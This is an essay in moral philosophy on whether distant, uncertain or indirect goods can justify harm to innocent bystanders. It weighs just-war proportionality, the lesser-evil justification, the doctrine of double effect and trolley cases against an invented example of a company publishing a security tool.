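# Can Distant or Indirect Goods Justify Harm to Innocent Third Parties?

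## What does it mean for a distant good to offset a harm?

Some acts that do a great deal of good also injure or kill people who have no part in them. An air raid on an arms factory may kill a family in the next street, and a fire engine on its way to a blaze may run down a pedestrian. In both moral philosophy and the law of war, the good can be weighed against the harm in such cases, within limits that are much debated. These judgments are harder when the good is distant, in the sense that it will come only decades later, by an indirect route, or only if other people do their part. Philosophers have not settled whether such goods can justify harm to bystanders, but generals, regulators and companies still have to act.

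Take an invented software company that has built a tool for finding weaknesses in the programs that run hospitals and water plants. If the company publishes the tool, criminals will pick it up along with everyone else, and on the best available estimate their attacks will kill 10 people within a year: patients whose ventilators stop, say, or townspeople who drink badly treated water. The ten have nothing to do with the company or with the criminals. In defence of publication the directors point to four goods:

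- Hospitals and water plants will run the tool on their own systems and repair what it finds. This will save 30 people in the same year from attacks that would have happened anyway.
- Laboratories will adapt the tool's methods to medical research. There is a 1% chance that this leads, in 20 years, to a treatment that saves 10,000 people, which comes to 100 expected lives.
- The company will earn revenue.
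- The revenue will pay for work that may prevent some later disaster. Nobody has put a number on this.

One of these goods offsets the ten deaths if it counts against them in deciding whether the company may publish. The ten people are still dead, and their families may have a claim on the company even if it was right to publish.

Suppose too that the company has no less harmful way of getting the same results. If it could save the same 30 people by giving the tool privately to the hospitals, without arming the criminals, publication would fail the separate test of necessity. Whether a good offsets a harm is a question of proportionality. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Proportionate Defense* (2013–14), writes that necessity compares an act with other means to the same end, while proportionality compares it with doing nothing to prevent the harm.

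### Harming an attacker and harming a bystander

People may sometimes kill in a good cause, so the special protection of the ten needs explaining. David Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, starts from two cases. In one, a man can save an innocent victim only by killing the villain who is attacking him. In the other, a man rushing to save an infant from falling off a precipice knocks down a bystander and bruises his ribs. Both men act permissibly, but for different reasons. The villain is *liable* to the harm, meaning that he has lost his right against it through his own conduct, so killing him does not wrong him and calls for no apology. The bystander has done nothing to lose his right, and because the rescuer overrides it, he owes the bystander an apology or compensation.

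The bystander in this story is an innocent third party, someone who does not pose the threat, is not responsible for it, and has not agreed to bear the risk. The usual defence for harming such a person is the lesser-evil justification. As McMahan states it, harming someone who is not liable can be permissible when it is necessary to spare others who are not liable a *substantially* greater harm.

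The liability and lesser-evil justifications also differ in which goods count. If Rodin's villain were a famous surgeon on whom five patients depended, he would be just as liable, because the patients have no bearing on what he has forfeited. But if the bruised bystander were a surgeon whose injury kept him from operating, his patients would plainly matter. On Rodin's account, liability depends on a narrow comparison between the parties to a conflict, whereas the lesser-evil justification depends on how things go in the world at large. This is why distant goods are an issue mainly when the person harmed is a bystander. McMahan (2014), in *Proportionality and Just Cause*, points out that nobody can be liable to be harmed for the sake of a good whose absence is not his responsibility. That rule excludes most distant benefits when the person harmed is an attacker. There is no equally simple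 rule for bystanders, although Thomas Hurka has argued that only certain kinds of good count in war.

Each justification has its own limit, and just-war theorists now commonly use McMahan's names for these limits. *Narrow proportionality* requires that the harm to a liable person stay within what he is liable to, so someone who can escape a vicious pinch only by killing the pincher has to put up with the pinch. *Wide proportionality* requires that the goods that count outweigh the harm to people who are not liable. McMahan's example is Bernard Goetz, who shot four panhandlers in a New York subway car in 1984. McMahan judges that Goetz failed both tests, the wide one because his repeated shots endangered other passengers who could not get out of the car.

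In the software case the criminals are not harmed, so narrow proportionality does not apply and the justification depends entirely on the wide test. Harming an attacker more than he is liable to be harmed can sometimes be justified if the excess is the lesser evil, but McMahan holds that when harm to a person who is not liable fails the wide test, no further justification is available.

McMahan's examples give some idea of how much greater "substantially" greater is. He thinks that a strike which kills 10 civilians as a side effect of saving 20 other people is disproportionate. In another essay, *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, he gives the range of ratios he considers defensible for soldiers with a just cause. On the strictest assumptions, they may kill one bystander only if they save perhaps five people. On the most permissive, which allow people to favour themselves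 and soldiers to favour those they have a duty to defend, they may kill five or six to save one. A software company can hardly claim a tie of that kind to hospital patients in general, so the strict end looks like the better guide, though only a rough one, because McMahan's soldiers do the killing themselves and the company only equips the people who do it.

Still, the case for publishing depends on how much weight the medical good gets. At five to one, saving 50 lives is needed to offset ten deaths. The repairs save only 30, which is 20 too few. Counting the medical good at full weight brings the total to 130.

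### Five things that "distant" can mean

The directors' critics will say that the medical good is too distant or too indirect to weigh against ten deaths this year. "Distant" and "indirect" cover at least five separate properties, and the four goods have different combinations of them.

| Good | Time | Causal route | Others' choices | Probability | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Same year | Short | Technicians | High | Prevents deaths |
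| Medical research | 20 years | Long | Researchers, funders, doctors | 1% | Prevents deaths |
| Revenue | Same year | Short | Customers | High | Pure benefit |
| Averting a later disaster | Unknown | Longest | Customers, researchers, governments | Unknown | Prevents serious harm |

**Time** is how long after the act the good arrives. **Causal route** is the number and nature of the steps in between. The two can vary independently. A sapling planted today gives shade in 20 years by a very short route, while a rumour can pass through a dozen people in an afternoon. Rodin puts temporal and causal proximity under one heading in a list of 14 factors that affect an attacker's liability, but he gives a separate example of each. For time, he imagines a man dying of an injury that someone culpably inflicted on him a year ago, who could survive only by killing his attacker for the organs. For causal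 route, he imagines a cutler who made the knife that a third party is now using to threaten a life. It is not clear in either case that killing the remote person would be legitimate self-defence. Rodin admits that it is hard to explain why proximity should matter in itself, rather than as a sign of how responsible someone is. His examples also concern the distance between a person and a *harm*, so a claim about the distance between an act and its *benefits* would need its own argument.

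The cutler's case also involves **dependence on others' choices**, since his knife threatens nobody until somebody picks it up. The company is in much the same position. McMahan discusses the general problem using a state that is fighting a just war when its enemy threatens to destroy an ally's capital with a nuclear weapon unless it stops. He finds it hard to believe that the deaths the enemy would cause count for nothing in the state's decision, and equally hard to believe that they count the same as deaths from a natural disaster. He leans towards giving them somewhat reduced weight. If the same goes for the software case, the ten deaths count for a little less because criminals choose to cause them. But the 30 lives saved by repairs also depend on other people's choices. A critic who excludes the medical good because it relies on researchers has to explain why the repairs, which rely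 on technicians, should count. Perhaps the difference is that technicians have a duty to protect their patients and will very probably do it, but then dependence on others' choices is not enough by itself to exclude a good.

The ordinary way of weighing goods against harms already accounts for probability. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, argues that the traditional rule against fighting hopeless wars needs no separate statement, because if a war has little or no chance of achieving the relevant goods, its destruction is out of proportion to its *expected* benefits. The same reasoning has already reduced the 10,000 lives in the software case to an expected 100. Reducing them again because the odds are poor would discount for the same low probability twice. There may be grounds for doing so, since in 99 cases out of 100 ten people die and the medical research saves nobody.

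The last factor is the **kind of good**. The revenue is prompt and close to certain, yet it looks like the weakest of the four goods as a reason for letting ten people die. It is a pure benefit, because it makes people better off without preventing a harm to them. McMahan thinks that making the affluent more affluent is less likely to weigh against harm to bystanders than, say, keeping civilians from being wounded. So a good can be near in every other respect and still count for little. The line between pure benefits and preventing harm is not perfectly clean, though. McMahan remarks that saving a life gives the person more of the good things in life rather than sparing them an intrinsic harm such as pain; nobody concludes from this that saving lives is a minor benefit.

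It also matters who receives the good. McMahan allows that one may harm a person to spare *that same person* an only somewhat greater harm. If the attacks would otherwise have killed the same ten people more painfully, the company would not need a ratio anywhere near five to one. But the 30 and the 10,000 are other people, so the wide margin applies.

The medical good is late and indirect, depends on many people, and will probably never arrive at all. If a reader judges that it cannot offset the ten deaths, the way to find out which of these features matters is to change them one at a time. In one variant, the research is certain to save 100 people, but still in 20 years. In a second, there is a 1% chance of saving 10,000 people this year. In a third, 100 people are certain to be saved this year, but only after a long series of decisions by strangers, each of whom is sure to cooperate. A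 reader who accepts the first variant but rejects the second was worried about the odds. Another reader may accept the second but reject the first because of the delay, so the two agree about the original case while holding different principles. A third may accept every variant and still reject the original, in which case the combination matters. Ordinary experience doesn't help much in separating these features, because late goods are usually also uncertain and dependent on other people.

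### Three versions of the principle

There is a similar spread in what a critic might want done with a distant good. The principle that distant goods cannot justify harm to innocent third parties comes in at least three versions:

- *Exclusion.* Distant goods count for nothing against the harm.
- *Discounting.* They count, but for less than the same good would if it were near.
- *Threshold.* They count only if they are very large, above some high minimum.

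We still have to specify which kind of distance each version involves, so there are about fifteen principles, and an argument for one may not support similar ones.

McMahan considers a rule similar to exclusion by causal route while looking for one that both sides in a war could follow. Under this rule, harm to civilians would be weighed only against the harms that an attack *immediately* prevents. An attack on a missile launcher beside a family's house would then be proportionate if the launcher was about to kill enough people. He rejects the rule because many attacks in a just war kill civilians and prevent no immediate harm but bring victory closer, and he thinks some of these are clearly permissible. His objection concerns the causal route, but since victory also tends to be months away and uncertain, it counts somewhat against excluding goods by time or probability as well, at least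 in war.

The three versions give different results in the software case. The figures below keep the demand for 50 lives and leave out the revenue and the possible later disaster. The discount rates and the threshold are arbitrary.

| Treatment of the medical good | Lives counted | Reaches 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 30 | No |
| Discounting to one tenth | 40 | No |
| Discounting to one half | 80 | Yes |
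| Threshold of 1,000 *expected* lives | 30 | No |
| Threshold of 1,000 *possible* lives | 130 | Yes |
| Full weight | 130 | Yes |

Discounting changes the outcome at a weight of one fifth, where the 100 expected lives count as 20 and the total is exactly 50. Anyone who defends a discount therefore has to explain its size. Anyone who defends the threshold version has to specify whether the minimum applies to the 100 lives the research saves on average or to the 10,000 it might save.

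Strict act utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, will reject all three versions. On their theory, as Rodin notes, only the size and probability of the harms and benefits would matter. A life saved in 20 years or through a dozen intermediaries still counts as one life. Time, route and other people's choices matter only if they change the odds. On this view, exclusion ignores 100 expected lives, discounting treats each of them as a fraction of a life, and a threshold counts 999 lives for nothing but 1,000 in full. The company should publish because 130 lives outweigh ten. On the same view, it should publish even if the repairs saved only 11 people and there were no medical research, because the benefits don't have to exceed the harms by any particular margin.

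It also has to account for the fourth good. If the company's later work had one chance in a million of averting a disaster that would kill a billion people, that alone would add 1,000 expected lives, ten times as many as the medical research. Even a very unlikely benefit could therefore outweigh almost any harm to the people nearby if it were large enough, which is a large part of the principle's appeal.

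But a person can reject the plain sum without accepting any of the three versions. They might require five lives saved for every bystander killed, and still count every life at full weight, whenever and however it is saved. That requirement rests on the idea that killing people is worse than letting them die, which gives no reason to treat lives differently because they are saved later, with less certainty or through other people's actions. A special rule for distant goods needs a separate justification, one that explains why delay, long odds or reliance on strangers makes a good less able to offset a harm.

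## Which kinds of good can justify killing bystanders in war?

A war to drive out an invader may also end a recession, advance a branch of science, or please soldiers who are tired of training. Anyone judging whether the war is worth the civilians it will kill has to decide which of these goods count. Just-war theorists have argued mostly about what kind of good each one is, and much less about how distant it is.

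The simplest answer is that every kind of good counts. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), describes two versions of this view. James Turner Johnson requires a war's total good to outweigh its total evil. Douglas Lackey finds this too strict, and would call a war for a just cause disproportionate only if it did a great deal more harm than good. The view differs from utilitarianism because a war still needs a just cause and doesn't have to be the best thing the state could have done.

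Lackey's generous margin is hard to defend when applied to bystanders. McMahan, in *Proportionality in the Afghanistan War*, holds that harm to innocent people, even as a side effect, can never be proportionate if it exceeds the harm averted. But Lackey counts all the harm of a war, including the deaths of enemy soldiers, and a war can kill more people than it saves without killing more bystanders than it saves.

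Hurka objects that both versions count the wrong goods. Suppose a war would kill too many civilians to be justified by the territory it would recover, but would also lift the world out of a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. Hurka thinks the war would still be just as disproportionate. He takes the same view of a war that would speed the development of nuclear power, and of one that would satisfy soldiers eager for real combat. He relies mainly on these examples, and they are not equally convincing. Hardly anyone would trade a civilian's life for a soldier's enjoyment of battle. But a recession ruins people who had nothing to do with the war, and a new technology might save lives, so it is less obvious that ending a recession or speeding up a technology counts for nothing.

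### Goods that can add to the case for a war

Hurka proposes to count only the goods contained in a war's just causes, so a great deal depends on how long the list of just causes is. He lengthens it by using a distinction from an article on the Gulf War by McMahan and Robert McKim. A *sufficient* just cause is enough on its own to meet the just-cause requirement; the standard examples are resisting aggression and stopping genocide. A *contributing* just cause is not enough on its own, but a state that has a sufficient cause may also pursue contributing ones, and the good it achieves through them counts towards proportionality.

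Disarming a dangerous state is a contributing cause. On this view Israel was wrong to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, because a state may not attack another merely for having arms that it might one day misuse. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the coalition defending Kuwait could also aim to disarm Iraq and write disarmament into the ceasefire. Deterring other aggressors is also a contributing cause. The Falkland Islands had so few inhabitants that recovering them from Argentina in 1982 may not have been worth the deaths on its own, but recovering them and deterring future aggressors together may have been. Hurka compares this to criminal punishment. A court can't imprison a man because he is likely to commit a crime, but once he has committed one, it can set his sentence partly to restrain him and to discourage others.

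In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka adds that the sufficient cause must be serious. Otherwise, a state whose neighbour had wrongly jailed one of its citizens could go to war over the prisoner and justify nearly all the killing by appeal to disarmament and deterrence.

Hurka's restriction does not rule out distant goods. Deterrence counts even though it depends on what future governments decide, and he puts no limit on how late a good may come. He admits that he can find no feature that unites the contributing causes, but two of his examples suggest one. If an oil-producing country legally stops exporting and the world is about to fall into recession, preventing that recession does not count in favour of a war. If Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and cut off the oil of both, preventing the same recession would have counted, because the harm would have come from unjust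 aggression. The same people would lose the same jobs in either case, so what seems to matter is whether the good consists in preventing or correcting a wrong.

Hurka's remark that merely economic goods cannot justify killing suggests that money is too unimportant to set against lives. This is different from requiring that a good prevent a wrong. A cure for a disease is important enough, but it does not prevent a wrong, since a patient's illness does not in itself mean that anyone has wronged him.

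Hurka does not limit the harms that count against a war in the way he limits the benefits that count for it. Economic damage, setbacks to science and the pain of soldiers who do not want to fight all count against a war, even though the corresponding benefits count for nothing. But when he turns from whole wars to single attacks, he lets a state count the financial cost of a safer tactic, because nobody can require it to spend billions of dollars to save a few enemy civilians. So money can weigh against bystanders' lives, at least when the state would otherwise have to spend it. Perhaps refusing a ruinous expense is morally different from killing people for profit, but then "economic" is too broad a name for what Hurka wants to exclude.

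### The No Sense argument

McMahan once had an argument for exclusion that did not rest on examples. He published it in 2004 and 2005, and the philosopher Frances Kamm, following Hurka, calls it the No Sense argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Only goods of certain kinds, the ones that make up a just cause, can justify the killing and wounding of war.
2. If a good counts against a war's harms in the test of proportionality, it helps to justify the war.
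3. So if any other good counted, a good of a kind that cannot justify war would help to justify it, and that makes no sense.
4. Therefore the only goods that count are those that make up the just cause or help to achieve it.

The problem appears at the third step, because "cannot justify war" is ambiguous. It may mean that a good can't justify war *by itself*, as with disarmament and deterrence. In that case it isn't absurd for the good to help justify war, just as one member of parliament can't pass a bill alone but still gets a vote. The phrase may also mean that the good can't even help, but then the first premise already assumes the conclusion.

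McMahan later gave up the argument, and in his 2014 essay he identifies two main mistakes in it. The first was his assumption that each goal of a just war must be serious enough, taken alone, to make the people responsible for the wrong liable to attack. He imagines a government that restricts religion, censors the press, bans strikes, forces people into jobs, rigs elections and gives dissenters short prison terms. No minister is liable to be killed just to end the censorship or any other single abuse. But each minister shares responsibility for all of the abuses, and the harms to which he is liable may add up to something as bad as death. If so, ending censorship can be part of a just cause even though it is not a just cause on its own.

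This correction lets in more goods, but only goods that involve preventing or putting right a wrong. Economic growth and medical progress stay out.

The second mistake, which matters more for bystanders, is that McMahan had not yet separated narrow from wide proportionality. The No Sense argument holds for the narrow test, since an enemy soldier who did not cause the recession cannot be liable to harm as a means of ending it. McMahan now calls this version of the argument trivial, because it follows from what "liable" means. Even so, *Liability and Just Cause* (2007), a reply to his earlier work, objects that he ties the purpose of force too closely to the particular wrong the target has done. This might matter for deterrence, because the soldiers of one aggressor are not responsible for the next aggressor's plans.

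The No Sense argument does not apply to bystanders, because a lesser-evil justification does not require that the harm it prevents be someone's wrongdoing. In Rodin's example, a rescuer may knock a bystander aside to save an infant from going over a precipice, even though nobody pushed the infant towards it.

A wider range of goods can justify harm to a bystander than to an attacker. The bystander is protected instead by the requirement that the good be far greater than the harm to her, whereas a culpable attacker may be liable to suffer more harm than he would have inflicted.

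### Excluded altogether, or only against deaths?

Some goods may still be unable to offset some harms. McMahan tests this with the economic effects of America's entry into the Second World War. Suppose the government could foresee that the war would leave many Americans poorer and others much better off. He thinks the gains could outweigh the losses, even if the winners never compensated the losers. It also doesn't matter much that both groups are American. If the war had unavoidably caused hardship to some British civilians, much greater benefits to other British civilians, or to French ones, could have outweighed it.

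So economic benefits can count against economic harms to bystanders, but it doesn't follow that they count against deaths. McMahan agrees with Hurka and Kamm that some goods seem not to count against the harms of war, "or at least against certain types of harm". This qualification is compatible with a rule of *comparable* harms, on which a good can offset a harm only if the good is not far less serious in kind than the harm.

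Suppose a war kills 1,000 more bystanders than its just cause can justify, costs some civilians $50 billion, and brings other civilians $300 billion. If economic benefits never count, nothing offsets the financial losses or the extra deaths. If they count only against comparable harms, the $300 billion offsets the $50 billion in losses, but the 1,000 deaths still make the war disproportionate. If they count against all harms at a reduced weight, the remaining money partly justifies the deaths, and a large enough sum would fully justify them.

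Only the rule of comparable harms fits both Hurka's judgment about the recession and McMahan's about the losses. Hurka seems to have moved towards it. In *Proportionality in cyberwar and just war theory*, Fredrik Hjorthen and James Pattison (2023) report that in later work he counts a war's economic benefits when they reduce its net economic harm, but not when they would produce a net economic gain.

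The rule has its own difficulty, because economic gains usually bring other goods too. Ending a depression, for example, may also save people from hunger. A defender of the rule can count those people as lives saved and leave out the rest of the extra income, but then part of the economic recovery does weigh against civilian deaths, contrary to Hurka's original example.

### Counting everything, with different weights

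Hjorthen and Pattison go further and argue that every foreseeable good and harm should count, though not equally, in both cyber-operations and ordinary war. On their "Permissive View", harm that a state does directly to innocent people weighs more than harm in which its agency is less directly involved. Consent, liability and fairness also affect the weights. A benefit may even count *against* an operation if it goes to people with no reasonable claim to it.

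One of their examples is the $4.4 million ransom that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid to hackers in 2021. The FBI apparently hacked back and recovered about $2.3 million. Hjorthen and Pattison would count the recovered money, any damage to the hackers' machines, the experience investigators gained, and the encouragement to other victims to come forward.

They reject two restrictive views. Against Hurka's they make three main objections:

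- A list of contributing causes with nothing in common looks arbitrary.
- If economic harm matters, it is unclear why economic benefit should not, and nobody can tell whether a measure does economic harm overall without counting both.
- Some cyber-measures hurt hardly anyone. If a state merely tracks an attacker's network to gather information, it would be odd to ignore the commercial value of the better defences that result. But if every benefit counts for a harmless measure, why not for a harmful one?

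The other restrictive view comes from Christopher Eberle, who counts only goods that people have a right to and evils that wrong people. Hjorthen and Pattison reply that philosophers disagree about what rights people have, and that some things matter even though no one has a right to them. If the Allies could have foreseen that fighting the Second World War would bring radar, and that radar would greatly help later generations, they would have had a reason to count that benefit. Hjorthen and Pattison also argue that if a state could fight either of two wars, and only one would force it to cut investment in green technology, it should obviously prefer the other. They conclude that if such effects matter when comparing two options, they matter to proportionality too.

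The best reply is that a good can break a tie between two options without being able to justify either. If the software company had two ways of publishing its tool, each of which would kill the same ten people, it might reasonably choose the one that earned more, but that doesn't show that the earnings help make the deaths permissible. The rule of comparable harms also answers the last two objections to Hurka. It allows economic gains to offset economic losses, and small benefits to justify measures that do only small harm. The same standard applies to harmful and harmless measures, and more goods count in the harmless case because there is less for them to outweigh.

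Hjorthen and Pattison also set aside, as a separate question, whether many small benefits can add up to outweigh a grave harm. Whether the revenue in the software case can justify the deaths depends mainly on that question. If a dollar has any fixed weight against a death, however small, some number of dollars outweighs the death. If no number of dollars can outweigh a death, the revenue counts in principle but makes no difference to whether the ten deaths are justified.

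They do consider the worry that their view would permit too many attacks and be easy for states to abuse. They reply that, in practice, states blame the wrong attacker and damage civilian systems, so only serious wrongs should count as a just cause for a cyber-response. This would prevent many bad operations, but it doesn't answer Hurka's example. The war that ends a recession already has a just cause, and a stricter standard for just causes would not stop the economic benefits from making the total good outweigh the harm.

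### Lives that the money could have saved

A war also uses up money that could have done good elsewhere. Hurka denies that the Gulf War would have been disproportionate simply because the money spent on it would have done more good as aid to Africa. McMahan and McKim took the same view, even if the aid would have saved more lives than there were people in Kuwait.

Oberman (2017), in *War and poverty*, thinks that deaths from poverty sometimes count against a war if the money spent on it could have prevented them. He imagines a state whose crops have failed and whose neighbour has seized a worthless strip of its land. If the state fought with its old weapons, it could win the strip back, but 1,000 of its citizens would die, which is too many. If it bought new weapons, it could win quickly and lose hardly anyone in the fighting, but it would have no money left for food, and a million people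 would starve. If the first war is disproportionate, the second surely is too, even though almost none of its victims die in the fighting.

Not every forgone benefit is a cost of war. A rich state that defends its territory could have spent the money on a new television for everyone in the world, and the missing televisions do not count against the war. Oberman's explanation is that the state has a duty to prevent famine and no duty to give away televisions. Poverty therefore makes a war disproportionate when three things are true:

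- The state has a duty to relieve it.
- The state cannot do so if it fights, at least without breaching some other duty.
- The resulting losses, added to the war's direct harms, outweigh its benefits.

By Oberman's figures, the cheapest aid programmes save a life for $3,000 to $4,000, and the United States spent $1.1 billion on its intervention in Libya. At $4,000 a life, that money could have saved 275,000 people, if programmes that cheap could have absorbed it all. Oberman argues that if there is a limit to what a government may make taxpayers give up for other people's benefit, spending on a humanitarian war leaves less for aid, even in a rich country.

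Hurka can't easily resist this. He counts harms of every kind, so he can't dismiss starvation as the wrong kind of harm. In *Proportionality and Necessity* he also compares a war with the least beneficial thing the state could *permissibly* have done instead. If the state isn't permitted to let its people starve, he must compare the war with a peace in which they have enough food, and the million deaths count against the war. He could still deny that rich states owe foreigners aid on anything like this scale.

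Oberman also discusses a case in which you can save either 100 people from an arsonist's fire or 101 people from a fire started by lightning. He thinks you should clearly save the 101. If he is right, whether the danger comes from a wrongdoer matters little or not at all when choosing whom to rescue. Someone could accept this and still hold that only preventing a wrong can justify *killing* a bystander. The case of the infant at the precipice counts against that position, though not decisively, because the rescuer causes only bruises.

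### What this means for the software tool

A company does not have a just cause in the sense that applies to war. The nearest equivalent in the software case is stopping criminals from attacking hospitals and water plants, which the repairs do, saving 30 lives. The table shows the results for the other goods, using the earlier requirement of 50 lives saved and the estimate that the medical research has an expected benefit of 100 lives.

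| Which goods count | Revenue | Medical research | Lives counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | Counts | Counts | 130, plus the revenue |
| Only those in the just cause | Excluded | Excluded | 30 |
| Only those people have a right to | Excluded | Probably excluded | 30 |
| Only against comparable harms | Excluded against deaths | Counts | 130 |
| All, with different weights | Counts for something | Counts | Depends on the weights |

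On Hurka's view, the company falls 20 lives short. The medical research, like nuclear power, is scientific progress that comes as a by-product, and the patients it might save are not victims of the criminals. Eberle's view probably gives the same result, since he does not count technological developments. Hjorthen and Pattison point out that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in scientific advancement, but this right probably does not give anyone a claim to a treatment that does not yet exist.

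McMahan's present position removes his old reason for excluding the research, but he does not specify how much weight the research should have. He treats that mainly as a question of justice in distributing harms and benefits. Oberman's fire example suggests that a life saved from disease should weigh about as much as a life saved from an attack.

The revenue is a weak reason on almost every view. It might offset other businesses' cleanup costs from the attacks, but it is hard to see how any amount could make up for a patient whose ventilator stops. The medical research is harder to dismiss because it would save lives, and the attacks destroy lives. A critic who rules it out solely because of the kind of good it is must hold that only preventing a wrong can justify letting bystanders die, and the lesser-evil justification gives little support for that. A critic who still thinks the research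 is a poor excuse for ten deaths probably objects to something else, such as the long route to a treatment, the 20-year wait or the 1% chance of success.

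## Does it matter how the good and the harm come about?

The good and the harm can each come about in different ways. A raid on an arms factory may kill innocent people with the blast of the bomb, by setting off the explosives inside, or by provoking the enemy into shooting hostages. A strict utilitarian sees no moral difference between these deaths. Many other philosophers do, though they disagree about which features of the causal chain matter.

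### The doctrine of double effect

The traditional test is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic moralists developed and many just-war theorists still use. An act has a double effect when it produces one result that the agent aims at and another that he foresees but does not want. On the usual statement, he may go ahead if four conditions hold:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- He intends the good effect and merely foresees the bad one.
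- The bad effect is not his means to the good one.
- The good is great enough to outweigh the bad, and he has no less harmful way of achieving it.

*The Doctrine of Double Effect* works through a standard example in which a surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus. He foresees that the fetus will die, but removing the uterus saves the woman, and the fetus's death does not help save her.

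Kamm (2004), in *Failures of Just War Theory*, notes that the traditional doctrine of double effect absolutely prohibits intending evil. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses a weaker version, on which harm to innocent people is harder to justify when the agent intends it than when he only foresees it. Under this version, a terror bomber who kills civilians to frighten their government into surrender needs a stronger justification than a tactical bomber who hits a military site knowing that some civilians nearby will die.

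Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, tested the doctrine on what became the trolley problem. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, and he will kill anyone on the track he takes. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. Almost everyone readily says that he should steer towards the one. Foot compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both would exchange one life for five, but the judge's plan is appalling.

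The doctrine explains why. The driver doesn't need the man to die, and would be glad if the man found a foothold on the tunnel wall as the tram went by. The judge needs his victim to die, and if the hanging failed he would have to kill him some other way.

The software company passes this part of the test as easily as the driver. Its directors don't need anybody's ventilator to stop, and if all ten patients survived, the repairs and the research would still go ahead. The company still has to meet the fourth condition. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. Nobody's death was part of their plan, but earning a living cannot justify killing innocent people, whether one intends the deaths or only foresees them.

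It is hard to say exactly what an agent intends as a means. Jonathan Bennett argued that even the terror bomber needs the civilians only to look dead until their government gives in, so he could call their deaths a side effect. Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves people in his plans in a way that harms them, a test that McMahan accepts in part and tries to improve. The terror bomber does this, since he means his bombs to hit the civilians, but the company does not, since the ten patients have no part in its plans.

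Kamm doubts that intentions determine whether an act is permissible. She imagines a nation that takes up just causes only when doing so will kill children, because killing children is what it wants. The motive is monstrous, but she does not think it makes pursuing those causes impermissible. McMahan gives an example that supports the opposite view. A man asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, which exposes the uncle to a one-in-a-million risk of being struck by lightning. In one version the nephew just wants the windows closed, and in another he hopes his uncle will die so that he can inherit. The causal route to the uncle's death is the same in both, but McMahan thinks the difference in intention entirely changes the morality of the request. If Kamm is right, whether a company's release is permissible does not depend on whether the company means well or is greedy.

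### The hospital gas

Foot once thought the arguments for the doctrine conclusive. In her counterexample, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death does not help the hospital save the others, so it is a side effect, and one person would die to save five, as in the tram driver's case. Under the doctrine's conditions, the hospital should be permitted to make the gas. Foot thinks it is not, and she expects that the sixth patient's relatives would win if they sued.

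Many people share her reaction. The case is uncomfortably similar to publishing a dangerous tool, since the harm comes from making the thing that will do the good.

Foot's explanation rests on a distinction between *negative* duties, such as the duty not to injure people, and *positive* duties to help them. The tram driver will kill either one man or five, so he has a negative duty to each side and should do the least injury he can. The hospital would injure nobody by not making the gas, since the five would die of their illness. Making it would injure one patient in order to help others, and negative duties are generally stricter than positive ones. Foot concludes that the driver's reason for choosing fewer deaths does not apply to the hospital, but she does not claim that no amount of good could ever justify injuring the patient. The software company is in the hospital's position, because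 if it publishes nothing, other people's attacks will kill the 30.

Judith Thomson replied by replacing the driver with a bystander standing beside a switch. If he does nothing, he lets five people die, and if he throws the switch, he kills one. The hospital case involves the same choice, yet most people think the bystander may throw the switch, so Foot's explanation seems to rule out too much.

Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, recounts how Thomson came to reject her own example in 2008. She added a third track, where the bystander himself stands, and argued that he may not sacrifice the workman to save the five when he could sacrifice himself instead. Since morality does not require him to give up his life, he should let the five die. Thomson concluded that he may not divert the trolley in the original case either.

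Kamm objects that Foot's explanation also permits too much. Suppose the driver can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a man off a bridge into its path. Or suppose he can stop it only with a bomb, and a fragment will kill someone nearby. In both cases he would kill one person instead of five, so by Foot's reasoning he should do it. Kamm judges both acts wrong. If she is right, it matters how an agent causes a death, even when he will otherwise cause more deaths himself.

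### Harm from the good itself and harm from a means

Kamm's account of the difference is the *principle of permissible harm*. An act that does a greater good and a lesser harm can be permissible if the good causes the harm, or if the harm comes from something that constitutes the good rather than causing it. The act is impermissible if the harm comes from a means to the good, though Kamm would allow exceptions where the alternative is horrific enough.

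In the circumstances, the safety of the five consists in the trolley's turning away from them, rather than being a later effect of the turn. The man on the side track is therefore killed by an aspect of the good itself. In the hospital case, the fumes come from making the gas, while the five are still ill. Suppose instead that making the gas harms nobody, but the five patients recover and then breathe out a germ that kills the sixth. On Kamm's principle, the hospital may then go ahead.

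One of Kamm's other names for versions of the principle, "the Doctrine of Initial Justification," suggests a rationale. When the good itself causes the harm, the harm's justification already exists, whereas when a means to the good causes the harm, the victim may die for a good that is still only a prospect.

This makes it harder for distant goods to justify harm. A good cannot cause a harm that happens before it, so if people die before a distant good arrives, something else killed them, usually a means to that good. The ten patients die because the company publishes the tool, which is a means to the medical research. But publishing the tool is also a means to the repairs, so a strict reading of the principle would rule out publishing it for their sake too, even though the repairs save people within the year.

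Kamm thinks physical distance makes no difference. She considers a driver rushing five people to hospital in a car whose fumes will kill someone stuck beside the road. She thinks he may not proceed, and that this would still be true if the person were far away.

The principle is hard to defend when applied to bombing. Kamm lists several ways in which a raid on a munitions plant might kill children nearby. Her principle may permit the raid if the exploding plant kills them or the impact brings rocks down on their school, but not if the bombs themselves hit them. So whether the pilot acts rightly may depend on whether the metal that kills the children came from the factory or from the bomb, even if the target, the number of deaths and their certainty are the same. It is hard to see why that should matter, since the children have no stronger complaint in one case than in the other.

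It is also unclear why destroying the plant should count as the good, since the raid is meant to help win the war and so save people. If only those final benefits count as "the greater good", the plant's explosion is a means to them, and Kamm would have to condemn the raid. But if an intermediate stage can count, so could the supply of gas in Kamm's retelling of Foot's hospital case. The gas kills the bystander, so the doctors could claim that the good does the killing. Kamm needs some reason to count one stage as the good and not another.

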